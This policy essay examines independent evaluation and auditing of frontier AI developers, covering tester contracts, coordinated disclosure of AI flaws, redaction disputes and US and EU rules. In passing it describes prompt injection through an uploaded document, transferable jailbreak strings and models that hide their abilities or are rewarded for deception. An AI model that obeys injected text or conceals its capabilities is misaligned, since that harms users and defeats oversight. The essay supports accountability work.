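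The **analytic autonomy** part of the standard deals directly with control over methods and conclusions. It can't remove the pressure on evaluators to stay on good terms with a developer, and Bak-Coleman criticises the standard for not addressing future access. That is a fair description, but it is hard to see how evaluators could fix the problem by themselves. They would need a developer to promise access to several future models, or a law that guaranteed it.

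**Transparent methods and results.** Publishing a test's settings and dates lets other specialists judge the result, but general readers need more help. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), recommends that evaluators also explain why they developed a test and in which contexts its results apply.

**Sensitive information.** SecureBio states whether its redactions materially affect its conclusions. This is probably the most valuable practice in the standard, because readers can't otherwise know how much of the argument is missing.

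In September 2026 more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with stronger demands. The signatories want embedded evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with frontier developers, which would seem to exclude Accenture. They also ask for protection from retaliatory lawsuits, funding that continues after an unflattering report, and direct communication with the developer's board. Vals AI's chief executive, Rayan Krishnan, signed in a personal capacity. The letter is not binding, but developers and assessors could copy its conditions into their contracts.

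### OpenAI's terms for outside testers

OpenAI published its general terms for outside assessors in November 2025, a year before its embedded agreements. It offers every assessor money, free use of its models or both, though some decline. It never makes payment depend on the results. That rules out the crudest form of influence, but OpenAI still chooses the assessors and can decide not to invite one back.

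Assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews their publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The published contract excerpts are stricter, allowing an assessor to use its work for non-commercial research and publication only if OpenAI approves the text in writing. The excerpts set no deadline for approval and don't limit OpenAI's reasons for refusing it.

Confidential information includes OpenAI's unreleased models, their outputs, and anything the assessor discovered by using them. The definition of an unreleased model covers "versions and snapshots" that the public still doesn't have when the assessor wants to publish. If an assessor finds a serious flaw in a June snapshot and OpenAI releases a later version in August, the June snapshot remains unreleased, so the finding stays confidential unless OpenAI agrees otherwise. An assessor that can reproduce the flaw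 in the August version is in a better position, but under this excerpt it still needs written approval.

A more generous excerpt generally ends confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, and lets researchers publish non-commercial work based on the public version without approval. OpenAI describes the excerpts as illustrative, so the terms may differ between assessors. One excerpt makes the agreement itself confidential, which could prevent an assessor from telling readers about the restrictions it accepted.

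OpenAI has approved reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular, so the right of review hasn't stopped publication altogether. But readers can't see which reports OpenAI delayed, changed or refused. A better clause would give OpenAI 30 days to identify confidential passages and correct factual errors, after which the assessor could publish. If they disagreed about a fact, the report could include both versions.

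### Coordinated disclosure of AI flaws

An assessor's contract usually names someone at the developer to receive the findings. An independent researcher may have no such contact, and even an assessor may not know whom to warn when a flaw affects several companies' models. In software security, researchers deal with this through coordinated disclosure, reporting a flaw privately and publishing after the people responsible have had time to fix it.

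The AI field has been slower to build such a system. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 2)* (2024) describes an October 2024 workshop where Casey Ellis, founder of the bug-bounty company Bugcrowd, argued that finding AI vulnerabilities is very similar to finding software vulnerabilities. At the same workshop, Jonathan Spring of the US cybersecurity agency CISA wanted AI vulnerabilities to be handled within the existing system.

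Longpre and colleagues set out a fuller plan in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (March 2025). They recommend standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes that accept more than security bugs, and a centre to coordinate reports between everyone affected. They define flaws to include behaviour that breaks a policy on safety or other harmful effects, so a biased answer could qualify.

#### What goes in a flaw report

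A flaw report has to let someone else reproduce the problem and judge how serious it is. The example below is invented.

| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| Reporter | A university researcher, with contact details |
| System | A named chatbot, with its version and the dates of the test |
| Conditions | Default settings, with a document uploaded by the user |
| Flaw | A fake error message in the document makes the model ignore the user's instructions |
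| Policy broken | The developer's rule that uploaded text can't override the user |
| Frequency | 34 of 200 tries |
| Others affected | The same document works on two other developers' models |
| Status | Reported privately on 1 March, with publication planned for 30 May |

How often the problem occurs matters more than it would for most software bugs, because the model may behave properly on the next try. Naming the policy the model broke helps the developer decide who should deal with the report, but it can also let a company with vague rules reply that the model broke none of them. Reporters should therefore be able to describe the harm even when no written policy forbids it.

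#### Flaws that several models share

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou and colleagues used openly available models to calculate strings of text that made those models answer harmful requests. Some of the same strings also worked on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. A researcher who reported such an attack to only one company would leave the others exposed, and attackers might learn from that company's published fix how to use the flaw elsewhere.

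A coordination centre could handle such a report as follows:

1. It checks that the report is complete and tries to reproduce the flaw.
2. It finds out which other developers' models have the same flaw, and which companies have built products on those models.
3. It sends each of them the details it needs, with a common publication date.
4. It publishes the flaw on that date, leaving out any instructions that would still be dangerous.

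The usual 90 days before publication would be a reasonable starting point. A short extension might be justified if a developer is close to a fix, but a slow developer shouldn't be able to delay publication indefinitely. Some flaws can't be fully fixed, and nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. Users still need to know about those flaws so they can avoid risky uses.

The centre would hold working attacks, which would make it a target for thieves. It would need enough technical staff to sort serious reports from the rest. Carnegie Mellon University, which has long coordinated the disclosure of software flaws, already has an AI security response team and would be a natural candidate to run the centre. Developers could help pay for it, provided they had no say over individual reports.

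Confidentiality agreements are another obstacle, because an assessor who finds a shared flaw in an unreleased OpenAI model may need OpenAI's permission to warn Google or Anthropic. The contract should authorise the assessor in advance to send the centre a description of the flaw that omits the model's identity and other trade secrets. The centre could then warn the other developers without revealing where the report came from.

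### Redaction or suppression?

A developer can have good reasons to remove something from a report. In a protocol, I would distinguish details that could cause harm from the finding that readers need.

 A working jailbreak prompt belongs to the details, and the fact that the safeguards failed belongs to the finding.

| Subject | The developer may remove | The report should keep |
|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak | The prompt, until a repair is in place | That the safeguards failed, and how often |
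| Training | The method | That it rewarded deception |
| A biology test | Dangerous questions and answers | The score, and how it compares with experts' |
| A data breach | Victims' names and data | That the model reached private data |

A simple test for suppression is whether the developer would have removed the same passage if the result had been good. A developer that hides only failures is suppressing results, whereas it would probably hide the details of a monitoring system whether or not the system worked.

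The AI Evaluator Forum letter would allow redaction only for a limited time, to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. Intellectual property is the category most open to abuse, because a company can describe almost anything it does internally as a trade secret. The developer should have to explain each such redaction to the assessor, and someone outside both organisations should settle disputes.

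#### What a disclosed redaction reveals

Suppose, as an invented example, that 25 of every 100 reports contain a serious criticism of the developer. The developer makes redactions in 60% of the critical reports and 20% of the others, and readers can't see what it removed. That is 15 reports of each kind, so a reader who learns that a report was redacted should raise their estimate of the chance that it contains a serious criticism from 25% to 50%. If assessors can't disclose redactions, the reader has to assume 25% for every report.

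Now suppose an enforceable rule stops the developer from removing criticism, and the developer redacts 20% of both critical and uncritical reports. Readers then can't tell from a redaction whether the report was critical. A developer with legitimate secrets therefore benefits from strict rules, because readers have less reason to suspect it of hiding criticism.

The assessor can also help by saying whether the missing material affects the conclusions. If it doesn't, readers can judge the argument from what remains. Otherwise they have to rely on the assessor's judgement, so the assessor's funding, conflicts of interest and past accuracy matter more.

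In METR's November assessment of Anthropic, the company could redact any non-public information, according to a German translation of METR's summary in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the missing material. METR published its overall conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed much of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and acknowledged that the public had to trust its judgement more than was ideal.

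In a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish of Anthropic accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said the redacted material was commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. Both reasons are plausible, and the second concerns safety as well as commerce. METR could still report its main finding, that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed.

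The redactions affected an important part of the argument. METR found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but as Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic redacted the analysis of various bottlenecks. Readers can see METR's conclusion but can't judge how strong the evidence for it was. McCandlish's agreement with many of METR's conclusions offers some reassurance, but it is not quite an admission against Anthropic's interest, because the company was preparing to go public and investors might welcome faster progress.

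A second assessor could reduce readers' reliance on METR's judgement without making Anthropic's confidential information public. It would sign the same confidentiality terms as METR, read the unredacted report and publish a short statement on whether the redacted evidence supports the report's conclusions.

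## What laws and codes require

As of early December 2026, no US law in force requires a frontier developer to accept an outside test or audit, so Anthropic could lawfully refuse to let a second assessor read METR's unredacted report. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. In Europe, most large developers have signed a code that calls for outside evaluation.

| | EU AI Act and Code | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | New York RAISE Act | Federal FRONTIER Act | White House accord |
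|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status, December 2026 | Act in force; Code voluntary | Signed; audits from 2028 | Signed; auditor registry due by 2029 | Signed; takes effect January 2027 | Bill, under revision | Signed; voluntary |
| Must outsiders test? | Usually, under the Code | Yes, an annual audit | No | No | Yes, audits and assessments | Companies promise it |
| Who chooses them? | Developer; Commission for its own evaluations | Developer | Developer | Developer, if it uses any | Developer; government licenses some | Developer |
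| What access? | "Appropriate" access, usually for 20 business days | Law sets terms for auditors | None guaranteed | None guaranteed | Records, staff and systems reasonably necessary | None specified |
| Are testers protected? | From lawsuits and account bans, on conditions | No known safe harbour | No safe harbour | No safe harbour | Licensed assessors, from most lawsuits over catastrophes | No |
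| What becomes public? | Summaries, where needed to manage risk | Summary and redacted report | Details of auditors | Developer's framework and model reports | Summary and redacted report | Nothing required |
| What follows a breach? | Fines under the Act, up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Auditor can lose its status | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Up to $1 million a day | No legal penalty |

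### The EU's law and its code

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them and try to make them fail. It presumes such risk when training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers may do this testing themselves, but the European Commission's AI Office can also evaluate a model, either to check compliance when the developer's documents are inconclusive or to investigate a systemic risk. It may appoint independent experts and demand technical access, including to source code. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers who refuse.

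The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter commits signatories to having qualified independent evaluators examine a model, in addition to their own teams. A developer can skip this step if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. It can also go ahead without independent evaluators if it looked early and found nobody qualified, for example after a public call open for 20 business days, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

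The second exception is hard to avoid while so few organisations can do the work. But a developer could also cause a shortage by offering little money or poor access, so the Commission should ask to see the terms that evaluators turned down.

The Code calls for "appropriate" access, which may include fine-tuning, activations, gradients and a helpful-only version of the model. Charnock's levels AL1 to AL3 are one attempt to define "appropriate" more precisely. For most risks and methods, the Code treats 20 business days as a suitable minimum testing time. SecureBio had only four days with Astra, but that alone doesn't prove a breach, because the Code lets the time vary with the risk and the method.

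In the Code's measure on monitoring models after release, signatories also promise not to take legal or technical action against independent evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the developer's disclosure policy, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

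This clause is both a legal and a technical safe harbour. It also sets a deadline, an improvement on OpenAI's published contract excerpts, which set none. But it seems to cover only evaluators whom the developer has admitted under that measure, so a researcher with an ordinary account can't count on it. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025, so evaluators of its models can't rely on the clause either.

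### Illinois and New York

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, became law in early July 2026. It requires audits of frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

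Under Illinois SB 315, an auditor checks whether the developer follows its own published framework for managing catastrophic risks. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, according to a summary of the law by the software distributor Carahsoft. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report and send them to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The law also sets access and record-keeping requirements, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Only the attorney general can sue over a breach.

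New York's RAISE Act does not require such an audit, although it follows much the same template as Illinois's law and California's SB 53, which is already in force, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Advocates pushed for mandatory audits in California and New York, but neither final law includes them, MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports. Both laws instead require a developer to disclose how far outsiders took part in assessing its model, and a developer can comply by reporting that nobody did.

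### California's laws on auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. Both regulate the people who assess AI, but neither requires a developer to hire them.

SB 813 requires a state agency to write criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets these organisations accept market-rate fees from the company they assess, as long as payment doesn't depend on the result. Each organisation must report every year on its methods, funding and governance, but doesn't have to publish its findings. The agency can suspend or end a designation for conflicts of interest, misleading audit reports or poor cybersecurity.

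An earlier version of the bill could have protected developers from liability when someone sued over a certified model, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. The final law does not include this protection. It treats a developer's audit to a recognised standard as "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm.

A voluntary scheme needs to offer developers something in return for the effort and the risk of unfavourable findings, which is a good argument for a liability shield. But a developer that pays for its own assessment and gains immunity from a favourable result has a strong incentive to choose a lenient assessor. The people harmed would then bear the losses from a careless audit. California's compromise keeps some of the incentive to take part and lets a court examine how thorough the audit was.

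AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, anyone who sells or conducts a covered audit must be registered, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Members of the public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. Auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. If the November assessment had been a covered audit, this rule would have kept the METR evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic from working on it. An earlier draft also banned auditors from joining the company for 12 months after the audit, but the final law dropped that ban.

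The California Chamber of Commerce called the register "premature" because the field lacks objective standards for judging an auditor, according to Citizen Portal. The head of the Transparency Coalition, a supporter, replied that business depends on audited accounts and that registered auditors could bring similar confidence to AI. Both have a point, because a register can exclude auditors who hide conflicts of interest, but customers can't yet rely on it to show whether an auditor's methods work.

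### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It would create two kinds of outside scrutiny.

A "large" frontier developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would need an annual audit of whether it follows its own framework. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also have to hire an assessor licensed by the Commerce Department. The assessor would judge whether the framework and the company's practices are good enough, and report at least every six months.

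Auditors and licensed assessors could both see unredacted records and systems and talk to staff, as far as their work reasonably required. The developer could insist that auditors read documents on its premises and take no copies. A licensed assessor would have to state in its report any important limit on its access. It would send the report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't soften the findings first.

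The developer would then have 14 days to explain what it would fix, and the assessor seven days to judge whether that was enough. If the assessor found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. No other instrument in the table connects a private assessor's finding so directly to a power to stop a model.

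The public would get a summary and a redacted copy of each report within 30 days. Each redaction would need a justification, and officials could ask the Commerce Department to review any that looked too broad. These rules would settle some disputes that METR and Anthropic now have to settle between themselves.

The bill hasn't become law, and its final form is uncertain. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is reworking it and may go ahead without Obernolte. Unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats won both chambers in November, but *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a panel on which neither the Utah legislator nor the privacy advocate expected a comprehensive law within a year.

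Much of the dispute concerns state laws. The July text would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in areas that include outside audits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Trahan's outline of 19 November would let stricter state laws stand. Illinois has prepared for a federal audit rule. Its law requires a state agency to list federal requirements at least as strict as the state's, and developers could satisfy the state by complying with those, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. This partly addresses the industry's complaint about having to follow different rules in every state.

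### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page accord. Each company promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an "independent external auditor or evaluator" and an independent board committee to receive the reports. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the terms at length.

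The outsider assesses whether the company's controls work as intended, which is closer to an audit than to a test of a model. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord appoints no common auditor and specifies no testing method. The accord also sets no minimum access and doesn't require companies to publish the results. A developer could hire a firm for a week, send the report to its board and reasonably claim to have kept its promise.

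An executive order of 2 June 2026 also set up a voluntary federal framework for reviewing frontier models before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

### Testing a model or auditing a company

Suppose a developer commits in its framework to delay any model that scores above 50% on a test of weapons-related biology, and a new model scores 60%. An evaluator under the EU Code would measure the score. An Illinois auditor would check whether the company ran the test, recorded the result honestly and delayed the launch. If the framework had set the limit at 90%, the company could release the model and still pass its audit.

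The main weakness of auditing developers against their own promises is that a company that promises less can pass more easily. Illinois requires developers to publish and justify any important change to a framework within 30 days, so critics would at least see if a limit had been weakened. Cooley (2026) describes the law as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that the process works. That description is fair, but a clean audit doesn't mean that the model is safe.

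The FRONTIER Act's licensed assessors would have to judge the limit itself. Under the bill, risk reduction is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An assessor can estimate how often a model helps with a weapon, but has no agreed way to weigh a small chance of mass death against faster medical research. Two honest assessors could reach opposite conclusions, and the developer would choose which one to hire.

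A company audit can still reveal internal problems that a model test misses, and both the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act address risks from models that a company uses only internally. A developer of the most dangerous models needs both company audits and model tests, but no American instrument in the table clearly requires both. Even under the FRONTIER Act, the amount of direct testing depends on the assessor's approved plan.

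### A duty to be tested or a duty to give access

If a law requires only that a developer undergo testing, a poor test can satisfy it. Requiring the developer to give access as well lets the tester insist on what the work requires. The FRONTIER Act imposes both requirements, but only for the auditor or assessor the developer has hired, so a company that chose Accenture would not have to give METR access.

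The EU provides two routes for outside experts to get access to models. The AI Office can demand access for experts it chooses, but only for a specific reason, not for routine inspections. Under the Code's measure on released models, signatories also give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, its chain of thought and a version with the fewest safeguards. The developer sets the criteria for this access but must publish them. Free access could help a university team investigate a question that no company would pay it to study.

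The American instruments contain nothing comparable, and none of them gives independent researchers a safe harbour from computer-crime or copyright law. The FRONTIER Act protects licensed assessors from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model they assessed, unless their wilful misconduct led to death or serious injury. Without this protection, insurers might refuse to cover a small nonprofit against such losses. But the bill defines "catastrophic" as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An assessor whose test accidentally broke into a small company, as happened in 2026, would probably still face a claim from that company.

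Immunity could also make assessors careless. The bill partly corrects for this by revoking an assessor's licence if models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the assessor had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. This gives assessors a strong reason to report weaknesses, though it may also lead them to report too many.

### The case for a mandate

Mandates stop developers from refusing outside scrutiny. Anthropic broke no law when it didn't give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model before release, and neither did OpenAI when its embedded assessments fell short of Altman's promise of employee-like access. A mandate also protects more careful developers from competitors that save time and money by skipping outside scrutiny.

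Defenders of voluntary agreements can reply that the deepest access so far came without a mandate. Anthropic announced its first embedded assessors within days of Amodei's essay, while Illinois's first audits are more than a year away. Voluntary agreements also let companies try an unusual arrangement and change it after a few months. The accord's signatories say they are committed to outside audits whether or not the law requires them.

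But a developer can withdraw access as quickly as it offered it. Government schemes that rest on an executive order are also easier to abandon than a statute, though a statute takes longer to write. On his first day in office in January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's order on AI, including its duties for developers, and the June 2026 order restored only a voluntary review.

#### Could a law freeze weak methods?

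Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, told the panel that lawmakers first need to define what an audit measures and against which standards. This objection is serious because researchers still disagree about how to detect a model that hides its abilities, and a law based on today's tests might require companies to keep running them even after models have learned to pass them.

The statute should set out the duty and leave the methods somewhere easier to change. The FRONTIER Act does roughly this by having assessors propose their own methods and explain how they would keep them up to date. The government could revoke a licence if the methods became obsolete. Officials would need enough expertise to tell a good method from a bad one, which would be demanding for a new office. But waiting for settled standards would leave developers with the power to refuse in the meantime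 and give assessors less of the experience from which standards develop.

#### Are there enough assessors?

Only a few dozen organisations are in the field, so a mandate could create more work than qualified people can do. New firms might then sell cheap audits to companies that only want a certificate.

The number of assessors needed depends on what the law requires. Ten audits a year, each as large as Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI, would need about 20 full-time assessors, which seems achievable by 2028. Testing every major model for biological, cyber and deception risks would be much harder to staff, because the specialists are scarcer and several launches may fall in the same month. A law should therefore start with the largest developers and phase in the rest. Illinois's delay gives auditors about a year and a half to prepare. Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed assessments would not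 start until a year after the government had licensed an assessor able to take on a client.

#### Fines and the choice of assessor

A mandate also needs a penalty large enough to matter to a big company. Illinois's maximum fine for a repeat violation is $3 million, which a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue earns in less than an hour and a half. A thorough audit could cost more than the fine. The same company could owe $600 million under the EU's 3% limit, or $365 million for a year of daily violations under the FRONTIER Act. Bad publicity may matter more than Illinois's fine, but voluntary agreements rely on the same pressure.

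The larger gap is that the American mandates require an audit but let the developer choose the auditor. Rules against financial interests help, as would licences, but a company could still replace a critical auditor with a more lenient one that also meets the rules. Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator on the panel, said his state is considering how to prevent this conflict if it makes audits compulsory. A state could remove the developer's choice of auditor by assigning auditors and paying them from a common fund, as in the Gujarat experiment.
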